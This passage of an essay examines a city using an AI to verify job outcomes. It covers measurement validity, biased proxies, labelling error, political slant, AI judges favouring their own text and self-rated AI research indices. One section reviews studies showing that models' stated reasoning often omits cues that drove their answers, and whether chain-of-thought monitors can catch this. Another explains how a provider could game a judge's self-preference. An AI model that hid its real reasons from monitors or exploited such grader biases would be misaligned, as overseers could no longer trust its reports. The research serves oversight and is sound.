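In the city, the cleaner and her provider are in the subpostmaster's position. If the contract treats the AI's verdict as correct unless the provider proves otherwise, and only the vendor can see the logs, the city's procedures will contain the same presumption.

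### Asking the AI to explain itself

Unlike Horizon, a language model can answer questions. A provider could ask it why the cleaner failed, press it about the second employer and get fluent replies within seconds. On this view, the committee was wrong, and an AI is easier to cross-examine than most people.

The reply works only if the model's explanation accurately describes what produced the verdict. Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions and added a cue favouring one answer. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). The models shifted towards the suggested answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. In their written reasoning, the models almost never mentioned the cue and gave other reasons, which often sounded plausible.

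Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation isn't a sign of an honest one.

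*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got this correct answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which was not the calculation the researchers had traced.

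On the other side, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is much more informative when a task is too hard to do without it. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it can't do a long calculation that way. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan and colleagues, found that most of the leading models it tested could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly, through their reasoning. Asking follow-up questions made monitoring easier, which is some support for cross-examining a model. Vendors have since replaced the models in all of these studies, and the current ones may do better or worse.

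It is unclear which group of studies the city's cases resemble. An AI may need written steps to add up hours across eleven payslips, but the cleaner's surname or the tone of a message could sway it without them. A provider would most want to uncover that kind of influence.

People are also poor at explaining themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but when asked why, nobody mentioned its position. Their behaviour closely resembles that of the models that drifted towards (A), so the city can't reject an AI just because its explanations are sometimes wrong.

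Cross-examination works largely by comparing a witness's answers with facts she can't control, such as a phone log or what she said last week, while she risks a penalty for lying. Courts therefore don't rely on her insight into her own mind. If a human auditor says she phoned the hospital, the provider can check with the hospital. But when a model explains an old verdict, it produces new text from the file and the verdict, and it can easily produce a good defence of the verdict whatever caused it.

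The city can instead test the explanation with the same kind of altered copies it would use to test the AI beforehand. If the AI's stated reason is that the cleaner worked only 24 hours a week, and it still rates a copy showing 35 hours as "not decent work", the hours were not the whole reason. This is close to what Roth meant by impeaching a machine, and it can reveal influences that questioning cannot. The provider can run this test only if it has access to the same model and instructions and the complete file.

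## What is decided before anything is measured

Running altered copies of the hospital cleaner's file through the AI might confirm that it rejected her because she worked only 24 hours a week. But this test can't show whether 24 hours is too few for decent work, and somebody has to decide that before an AI or a human auditor can judge anyone.

Dell and Rambachan divide measurement into three stages. In discovery, people choose which features of the world to look at. In construct definition, they decide what counts as an instance of the construct, which is the thing they want to capture, such as decent work. The explicit rule they write for this is the operational definition. In observation, a person or a machine applies the rule to each case. For example, economists who study uncertainty about economic policy first decide that it is worth measuring, then define what kind of newspaper article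 expresses it, and finally use a model or a keyword search to check the articles. One economist may count articles on any economic policy, while another counts only those on federal policy. Both choices are defensible, and they may produce different results.

The city completed the first stage when it chose to look at people's jobs after six months rather than their debts or health. A rule about hours and wages belongs to the second stage, and the AI's work on the 10,000 files belongs to the third. Accuracy concerns only the third stage, because a verdict is accurate if it matches the rule. Dell and Rambachan call this accuracy observational validity and distinguish it from construct validity, which is how well the operational definition captures the construct.

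An AI can help with the earlier stages too. Dell and Rambachan describe work by Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), who trained a model to predict from defendants' mug shots which of them judges would detain before trial. Known facial features didn't explain much of what the model had learned. The researchers identified two new ones, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", and confirmed both on data they had kept back. In the city, an AI might find that people who soon quit their jobs had often had shifts cancelled at short notice, even if no form included a question about that. The council would still have to decide whether cancelled shifts make a job less decent.

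### A verifier that never errs

Suppose that 7,100 of the 10,000 former participants have some paid work in month six, but only 5,400 have at least 20 hours a week at a living wage. Suppose also that the city's verifier never makes a mistake. If decent work means any paid work, the verifier reports 71 percent and the city owes $14.2 million. If it means at least 20 hours a week at a living wage, the verifier reports 54 percent and the city owes $10.8 million. The verifier would get a perfect score on an accuracy test under either definition.

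The gap of 1,700 people and $3.4 million comes entirely from the choice of rule, which the verifier didn't make. A verifier using the stricter rule would have to mistakenly approve 37 percent of the people who don't meet it to increase the bill by as much.

Even the stricter rule doesn't specify whether a living wage is enough for a single adult or for a parent of two, or whether someone must work 20 hours every week or only on average. Such details can do a lot of harm. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) retells a case that Human Rights Watch reported from Universal Credit, a British benefit that depends on monthly income. The system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account in a one-month period. A claimant who was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could have both payments in the same period. Although both payments were real and the addition was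 correct, the system would then overstate her monthly wage as £2,000 and base her May benefit on that.

Jacobs and Wallach class this as a failure of reliability, the requirement that repeated measurements agree if what is being measured hasn't changed. The developers might have caught it by checking that a claimant's income came out the same whatever day the period began. The city could run the same kind of check on "month six".

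### Whether the rule captures the construct

A rule can be reliable without measuring what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach, who brought measurement theory from the social sciences to computing, think computer scientists often confuse a construct with its operational definition and so treat a score as the thing itself. They describe seven aspects of construct validity, all of which apply to the city's rule.

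| Aspect | What to ask | In the city |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A full-time nurse should pass, and a man with one shift a month should not |
| Content | Does the rule cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Hours and pay leave out safety and notice of shifts |
| Convergent | Do the results agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Compare verdicts with careful interviews |
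| Discriminant | Do the results reflect something else by accident? | Passing shouldn't depend on how tidy an employer's payslips are |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related facts that the rule doesn't use? | People who pass should be less likely to be looking for another job |
| Hypothesis | Do the results support what people have good reason to expect? | Decent work should go with fewer money worries |
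| Consequential | What happens when people act on the results? | Providers may turn away parents who can work only 18 hours |

Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree that needs argument as well as data. They warn in particular about comparing one weak measure with another. American courts use software called COMPAS to score how likely defendants are to reoffend, and it counts a new arrest as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with scores from other systems that rely on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people. In the city, two AIs that read only payslips could likewise agree that a cleaner paid in cash has no job.

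*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this framework to language models used as judges, and treats validity as dependent on context. A rule that suits hospital shifts may therefore be a poor fit for seasonal farm work.

The tests that vendors cite for their models often have the same weakness. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues (2025) of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half either used a contested definition of the ability they tested or did not define it. For just under half, the creators gave no argument or evidence that the benchmark measured that ability. A model's high score for "reasoning" is therefore weak evidence about how it would judge a job.

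### Cost in place of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, and many health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The data included the product's scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their diagnoses, laboratory results and costs.

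The health system wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, using insurance claims from the year before. It automatically selected patients for the programme if they were above the 97th percentile. Those above the 55th were referred to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

Among patients who scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and his colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

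On average, across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 percent more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.9 against 1.2), but their care cost only 12 percent more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). They made fewer outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits. This fits the researchers' explanation that Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients.

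The software did the third stage well. *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*, a set of slides on the study, describes its cost predictions as accurate. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) call this "competently predicting the wrong thing" in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. They warn that an audit that begins only after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. Auditors who compared this software's predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and his colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with patients' health, which the software wasn't predicting.

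None of this has to be intentional. Cost was a convenient choice because insurers already record it and sick people tend to cost more. If the city used payslips because they are already on file, people who work for cash would be in the same position as patients who couldn't get to a doctor.

### The value judgement in "decent"

Obermeyer and his colleagues counted illnesses to show that cost was a poor substitute for need, but no similar count can show that 20 hours is the right threshold for decent work. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls findings that depend on such judgements "mixed claims", meaning empirical claims with a value judgement in the definition of at least one term. One example is "unemployment negatively impacts well-being", which presupposes a view of what it is for a life to go well. The argument has four steps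 when applied to the city.

1. The city's report makes an empirical claim, that 54 percent of former participants are in decent work.
2. Nobody can check the claim without a definition of decent work.
3. Any such definition rests on a judgement about what a job ought to give a worker, and payslips can't supply that judgement.
4. Anyone who issues the finding therefore relies on a value judgement, whether they made it themselves or took it over from someone else.

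Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Alexandrova would say that even "unemployment" involves a view of what it takes to be out of work involuntarily, in answer to the objection that economists measure employment every month without moralising. She also lists dignity at work among the topics where the values are ethical and political. On the fourth step, she points out that a scientist can make such a judgement without noticing. A psychologist who uses her field's standard questionnaire on life satisfaction accepts its founders' view of what well-being is. Alexandrova's definition of mixed claims covers only claims about causes or statistical relations, but she adds that measures can be mixed too.

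She separates this from other ways in which values affect research. The council's values also influence its decision to study jobs at all and how much proof it demands. If a payslip is blurred, the city must decide whether it would rather pay for a job that doesn't exist or refuse to pay for one that does. The council would still face both decisions if the contract paid for 20 hours of work and never mentioned decency.

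The classic reply comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose *The Structure of Science* (1961) Alexandrova discusses. Nagel distinguished appraising from estimating. People appraise when they endorse an ideal and judge whether something lives up to it. They estimate when they judge how far something has the features that the ideal calls for. Once the council has agreed on 20 hours at a living wage, the AI only has to estimate, and whether the cleaner meets the rule is a matter of fact. A council member who thinks the rule is mean can still agree that she meets it. Alexandrova finds a similar attitude among scientists, who say it isn't their job to work out what true well-being is. She calls that attitude a big mistake in her post *Can the science of well-being be value free?*

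Nagel's distinction is a good reason to let an AI apply a complete rule, but the AI avoids value judgements only in cases the rule covers. If the rule mentions only hours and wages and the AI rejects the man whose employer twice paid him late, it is appraising again. The council's agreement shows who made the value judgement in the finding but doesn't remove it. Readers will also take "54 percent in decent work" as praise for those jobs, which the city could avoid by reporting that 54 percent work at least 20 hours a week at a living wage.

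One of Alexandrova's rules is to check whether a measure's value judgements are invariant to disagreements. The city could compare its providers under both definitions. If the same provider comes first under each, council members can agree to renew its contract without agreeing on what decent work is. The total bill fails this check because it differs by $3.4 million between the two definitions.

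### Asking the AI what is decent

The city could also skip the rule and ask the AI, for each file, whether the person is in decent work. Suppose it answers yes for 6,200 people. That number is between 5,400 and 7,100, so the model has evidently applied some standard, but nobody in the city knows what it is. The model may have counted 15 hours as enough, or excluded people whose messages contained complaints about a manager. Any political leanings it has could also affect the standard.

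The line is hard to find because, as Dell and Rambachan explain, the features a neural network uses to measure something depend on interactions among millions or billions of parameters, and inspecting those parameters generally doesn't reveal an intelligible rule. The city could test altered copies of a file to estimate how many hours the model requires of one cleaner, but the number might be different for a cook with a second job. Because nobody has written the threshold down, a provider that loses $2,000 can't dispute it.

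Human auditors would also bring their own ideas of decency to a question this vague. But two auditors would soon disagree about the same files, and the city would see that it needed a rule. A single AI could answer the same vague question consistently, which makes it attractive, but the city would then lose the disagreement that warned it a rule was missing.

The city could accept this and define decent work as whatever its chosen model labels decent. Dell and Rambachan consider this approach and find it consistent but hard to defend. Two cities with different models would be paying for different things under the same name. The definition would also change whenever a vendor released a new model, without a vote by either council. Jacobs and Wallach have a related worry about software in general, that settling a dispute about values inside a system's mathematics makes it harder for the people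 most affected to take part.

An AI can also make the choice of definition easier to see. Dell and Rambachan point out that a model can draft many slightly different definitions of one concept. Because checking the files again takes little extra work, the city could learn how many people would pass under each of ten definitions before choosing one. The council could see, for instance, how many parents it would exclude by requiring 25 hours instead of 20. According to Dell and Rambachan, the model still can't determine which definition answers its users' question.

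### Model and wording

Even with a written rule, someone still has to choose a model and word its instructions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these choices matter, using 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models did each task with five to seven versions of the instructions, producing 13 million labels in all.

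The researchers then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, most of them simple comparisons between two groups. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the original studies' labels, most of which came from people, and again with each set of model labels. A model's labels led to a wrong conclusion if they showed a statistically significant difference where the original labels showed none, missed a difference the original labels showed, or reversed its direction.

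GPT-4o, the best performer, found a difference in 26.3 percent of the cases where the original labels showed none. Where the original labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 31.7 percent of cases and reversed it in 4.3 percent. Its overall risk of error, averaged across the two kinds of case, was about 31 percent. For the smallest models the risk was about 50 percent, hardly better than the 53 percent from random labels.

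These errors came from researchers who picked a model and instructions in good faith, but someone who wanted a particular answer could produce many more. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a statistically significant difference. For 68.3 percent of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Using only the seven best models lowered the 94.4 percent figure to 69.7 percent.

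The same paper found that features of the instructions, such as whether they were detailed or included worked examples, accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in errors that the researchers could explain, which was itself only about 15 percent of the total. This result concerns the average effect of a type of instruction, so it is compatible with the figures above. A person looking for a particular answer had at least 90 combinations to try and needed only one to produce it.

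Accurate labels also didn't guarantee correct conclusions. On one essay task, some labels scored 93 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall, yet led to the wrong conclusion half the time. This can happen when the mistakes fall mostly on one group. If the city's AI got 7 percent of the 10,000 files wrong and all 700 mistakes were about one provider with 2,000 trainees, that provider's result could be off by 35 percentage points.

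The study has limits as a guide to the city. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may do better, although the gains from larger models were already shrinking within the study. Errors were most common where a difference was close to the threshold of significance. A city that only adds up payments doesn't run significance tests, but when it renews contracts it will want to know whether one provider's trainees do better than another's, which is the kind of comparison Baumann and colleagues tested.

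Human labels can correct some of these errors statistically. To make deliberate searching harder, the researchers recommend that people register their models and instructions in advance and report every combination they try. A provider that lost its contract could then find out whether the city had tried eight versions of its instructions and used the one that saved the most money.

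## What neutrality means, and how far an AI has it

Registering the AI's instructions in advance would show that the city hadn't tried several wordings and picked the one that cost it least. A provider could still complain that the AI was biased against it, and the official would probably reply that a machine has no reason to be biased. They would be arguing about neutrality, which has at least four meanings, and an AI can be neutral in one sense but far from neutral in another.

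### Four meanings

| Meaning | What it requires | What the city would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same rule for every case | Verdicts on files that differ only in irrelevant details |
| Impartiality | No favour to any party | Whether mistakes help one party more than another |
| Independence | No tie to a party that gains or loses | Contracts, ownership and fees |
| Freedom from contested values | No reliance on a value judgement that the people affected dispute | The rule itself |

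Each can exist without the other three. Suppose the city's largest provider, which places most of its trainees in hotels, writes the verification software and makes it count only hotel jobs as decent. The software is consistent because it applies this rule the same way to every file. But it favours its owner, belongs to an interested party and rests on a view of decent work that few people outside the hotel trade would share.

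Impartiality, independence and freedom from contested values can each occur alone. An auditor whose sister manages one of the providers can be impartial if she disregards the relationship so carefully that her mistakes fall equally on everyone, even though she goes by her own sense of decency and is stricter before lunch than after it. A retired judge with no ties to anybody can be independent even if he dislikes private companies and approves charities' doubtful claims when he is in the mood. Whether a payslip shows 31 hours is a question free of contested values, even if the person answering it is a provider's clerk who adds carelessly and rounds up when her employer gains.

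The clerk's case shows that whether an answer can be free of contested values depends on the question, whoever answers it. Choosing a better verifier wouldn't help the city avoid them, because calling something "decent" is itself a value judgement.

### The argument that a machine is neutral

The official's reply can be set out in four steps.

1. An AI has no stake in the result.
2. It applies one rule to every case.
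3. Anything that has no stake and applies one rule is neutral.
4. An AI is therefore neutral.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether they are true.

The people who build or buy a model may earn money from its verdicts, even though the model itself earns nothing. For example, a vendor's fee may depend on how many claims pass. Buckley, Byrne and colleagues write in *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* that AI systems "often align more with the interests of their creators and maintainers". They give this as a reason for public registers of AI systems but don't test it.

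In July 2025, for example, the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before answering, Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model). He guessed that Grok had based the search on the facts that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI. The company gave a similar explanation a few days later and changed the prompt. If both explanations were right, the owner's views influenced the model without anyone instructing it to consult them.

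Training can also give a model tendencies that nobody chose for their own benefit. Developers have people or other models rate a model's answers, then adjust it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If this left the city's model inclined to trust fluent writing, the provider with the best-written files would win more of the doubtful claims, and the other providers would lose out much as they would if someone had paid for that bias.

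The premise about one rule is an empirical claim, and it can be false even when the instructions are fixed. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues asked models to convict or acquit hypothetical defendants based only on something the defendant had said. The models convicted in 68.7 percent of cases when the statement was in African American English, against 62.1 percent for Standardized American English, although nobody had mentioned race. Those models are now old, but the city's AI would read trainees' text messages, so the altered copies in its tests should vary the dialect as well as the name.

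A verifier that satisfied both premises might still not be neutral. Suppose the city requires a payslip for every month. The rule is the same for all providers, but one that places cleaners in private homes will lose more claims than one that places clerks in hospitals. Anatole France made this point in 1894 with his joke about the law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The uniformity of the rule doesn't justify the burden on the cleaners' provider, though a good reason for the rule, such as preventing fraud, may.

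At best, the official's argument establishes independence and consistency. It sounds stronger because people who hear "neutral" tend to assume the other two meanings as well.

### Measuring political slant

A model's politics become relevant to checking payslips when the rule leaves something open, such as whether app-based delivery work with no fixed hours can be decent. Political parties disagree on that question.

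Many early studies gave models multiple-choice political questionnaires, and most models came out left of centre. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) showed that the answers changed when models could reply in their own words, and could also change with small differences in wording. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis, found a similar problem with questions from the World Values Survey. Answers from PaLM, a 2022 Google model, depended on whether it was asked how important religion is or how unimportant. Its answers on whether people would mind having homosexual neighbours did not look left-wing, as they were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands.

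*IssueBench* (Röttger et al., 2025) tests models with ordinary writing requests, because few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. It combines about 3,900 templates, such as requests for a blog post, with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways (neutral, for and against), for a total of 2.49 million prompts. The models tested leaned in much the same direction. On a subset of the issues, they were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters.

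In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had some 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. They perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, partly by making the answers more ambivalent. That instruction wouldn't help the city much, because the city needs a yes or a no for each file.

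Developers report more reassuring results from their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A GPT-5 model graded the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and presenting a political opinion as the model's own. OpenAI reported about 30 percent less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias.

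Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asked for the same task from opposite sides, for example an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and a Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade answers. GPT-5 agreed with the Claude grader 92 percent of the time, while human graders agreed with one another 85 percent of the time. The Claude grader scored two competitors above Claude, so it showed no obvious sign of favouring Anthropic's models.

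These results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's 0.01 percent is a share of all answers, most of which are about things like recipes and code. If one answer in a hundred touched on politics, the same number of biased answers would make up as much as 1 percent of the political ones. Westwood and his co-authors did their survey before GPT-5 came out. The methods also measure different things. A model may do well on Anthropic's test by writing equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage, yet give an answer that American readers find left-leaning when asked whether the minimum wage should rise.

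The city's use is closer to the last of these, because it wants the model to answer, not to argue a side on request. But none of the tests involved verifying jobs, and vendors have since replaced all of these models. A better test would be to copy a few hundred real files, add one politically loaded detail to each copy, such as that the worker had joined a union or that the employer was an oil company, and count how many verdicts changed.

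### Judges that favour their own output

Political slant appears only when the question is political, but a model can also favour text that resembles its own. Researchers noticed this because they now use models to grade other models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that some studies have found that graders give higher marks to outputs from their own model family, and that graders can also favour longer answers or particular keywords. It advises testing a grader on the specific task before relying on it.

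Models differ a good deal in how much they favour their own answers. In an early comparison, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than human judges did. For Claude-v1 the figure was about 25 percent, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself at all. They had too little data to be sure the effect was real.

Xu, Li and Jiang studied a case closer to the city's problem in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). They had models rewrite people's CVs, then simulated hiring in 24 occupations with a model choosing the shortlist. Applicants whose CVs had been rewritten by that model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with CVs written by people. Simple countermeasures targeting the model's ability to recognise its own writing more than halved the bias.

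*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) offers an explanation for why models favor their own text. Models gave predictable text higher marks than people did, whether or not the models had written it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so that text gets higher marks, as does other text in a similar style.

Some of this preference may be justified, since a strong model that rates its own answers highly may be right. Chen and colleagues tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where there is a correct answer (*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, 2025). Much of the stronger models' preference was justified. But when they got a question wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer their own wrong answer. Having them reason at length before judging reduced this problem.

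A provider in the city could exploit the effect without forging anything, by finding out which model the city uses and having that model write the summary at the front of each file. The advantage would probably be smaller than 23 percent, because counting hours leaves less room for taste than comparing CVs does, but at $2,000 a claim even a small advantage could be worth pursuing. The simplest defence is to give the AI the payslips and messages without the provider's summaries.

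### Values that the builders publish

So far these leanings look like accidents of training. Companies also choose some of their models' values deliberately, and the two best-known developers publish their choices.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In the 2025 versions, a section headed "Assume an objective point of view" covers contested questions. By default, the model should describe the significant views fairly, especially those backed by reliable sources, and give each attention in proportion to its support. It must not steer users towards an agenda of its own.

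Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side of a political divide. It says Claude should give balanced information, avoid loaded terms and generally not volunteer opinions on heated issues. If asked for its view, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. This restraint applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should usually say so, even if some people won't like it.

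The two companies therefore recommend similar conduct but describe it differently. OpenAI writes of objectivity and having no agenda, while Anthropic allows that the model may have opinions and asks it to show professional reticence. Anthropic's description seems safer for a buyer because it doesn't imply that the model's leanings are gone. Under either document, someone still has to decide which sources are reliable or which people are reasonable, and that decision determines which disputes get balanced treatment.

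Neither document would settle whether a delivery rider with no fixed hours has decent work. A model following either one would by default lay out the main views, but the city's form allows only yes or no. Unless the council has written a rule for app work, the model has to take a position on a question that its makers would prefer it to leave to others.

The US government has tried to make neutrality a condition for selling it language models. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits federal agencies to buying models developed under two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", includes accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and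 inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order cites a real failure, in which an AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Its rule as written would also apply to right-wing dogma. But DEI is the only dogma it names, and its preamble lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. The hospital software gave too little help to Black patients, which Obermeyer and his colleagues attributed partly to those patients' poorer access to care. A model that repeated this explanation would be reporting published evidence, but an official who took the list literally would consider it dogma. An official can't choose between these readings without taking a side.

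In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget required agencies to write the order's two principles into their contracts for language models and to collect certain documents from vendors, such as the acceptable use policy and a technical description of the model. Agencies must also give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. The guidance sets no score for a model to reach. The order allows a vendor to meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. In practice, much of what the government asks for is disclosure, which is easier to check than neutrality.

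### An index of Claude's work, rated by Claude

Independence is the kind of neutrality that is hardest for a vendor to supply by itself. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its own models do. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for outsiders to see what happens inside AI companies.

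According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reviewed internal records, including Slack messages, and classified 26 percent of the work in August as AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was AL3 or above, and none was AL5.

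Anthropic notes that Claude models made the ratings, so Claude was rating itself. Anthropic, which owns Claude, also chose the records and published the result. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of standard methods.

Nothing here shows that the figure is wrong, and it is hard to tell which way a bias would run. A high number might help sell Claude and would support the chief executive's public argument for slowing the whole industry down. A low number would reassure regulators. The studies of self-preference don't show which way the bias would run, because they measured how models rate the quality of text, and the index concerns who did the work.

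The 26 percent figure depends heavily on the fine distinction between "close direction" and "supervision." If more than 90 percent of the work is at AL3 or above and 26 percent is at AL4, then more than 64 percent is at AL3. A rater that moved one in ten of those AL3 tasks up a level would raise the figure from 26 to over 32 percent. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the figure itself, provided the same model rated both months under the same instructions.

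Outside reviewers can catch things that a company misses, even without special equipment. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic had relied on a staff survey about AI research. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

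Anthropic has said that it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor the index, among other things, and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A separate assessment shows that outside evaluators may see evidence they cannot publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see confidential material on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but kept the right to redact anything non-public. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

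That is considerably better than a company grading itself, because METR reached its own conclusions and told readers what was missing. But readers still can't check most of the reasoning and have to trust METR. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way. If the city's vendor let in an outside auditor on the same terms, a provider that lost $2,000 would learn that the auditor was satisfied but not see why.

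### Degrees of neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, accept most of the case against neutral AI but still think neutrality is worth pursuing. They argue that even the political centre is a position, and that taking no position favours whoever is already stronger. They add that training data carry people's biases, and that a model whose answers are balanced on average can still be biased in a particular case.

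The point about inaction applies to the city. If a payslip is missing and the AI answers no, the city saves $2,000 that the provider would have received with a yes. Sending the file to a person is fairer, but the city keeps the money until that person decides.

They reply that neutrality comes in degrees, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. They describe eight ways to approximate it and compare them on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and how much control users keep. None does well on all five. Refusing to answer is safe and clear but not useful, and it creates bias if the model refuses mostly on one side. Presenting every reasonable view is fair, but the result can be long and can make a weak view look as good as a strong one. "Uniform neutrality" does best in their comparison. It means giving users much the same answer whatever information the model has about them, and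 it falls short only on users' control.

Uniform neutrality suits a verifier because a verdict shouldn't depend on who the provider is. The city can also measure it by changing only the provider's name in copies of 1,000 files and counting how many verdicts change. If the AI changes 4 verdicts and a panel of human auditors changes 30, the AI is closer to neutral in this sense.

Human verifiers may well be bad at neutrality. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, compared American immigration judges who decided asylum claims in the same courts. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. Differences in the applicants' stories could hardly explain so large a gap between judges in the same court. The objection that an AI has leanings is therefore incomplete unless the people making it can say whose leanings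 they would prefer and how they know what those are.

This is the best defence of the official's proposal, but it applies to each meaning of neutrality separately. Extra consistency can't make up for a vendor's dependence on the providers for its income, just as careful laboratory work would not have made Gujarat's auditors independent of the plants that paid them. A good score on the name test also doesn't show that the rule is fair to cleaners who work in private homes.

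Some ties can't be removed, so a human auditor whose sister manages a provider declares the relationship and passes that provider's files to a colleague. A model can't declare such ties itself, but the city's contract can require the vendor to list its other customers. If a provider is on the list, the city can give that provider's files to another company's model or to a person.

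## Why a machine's finding looks neutral

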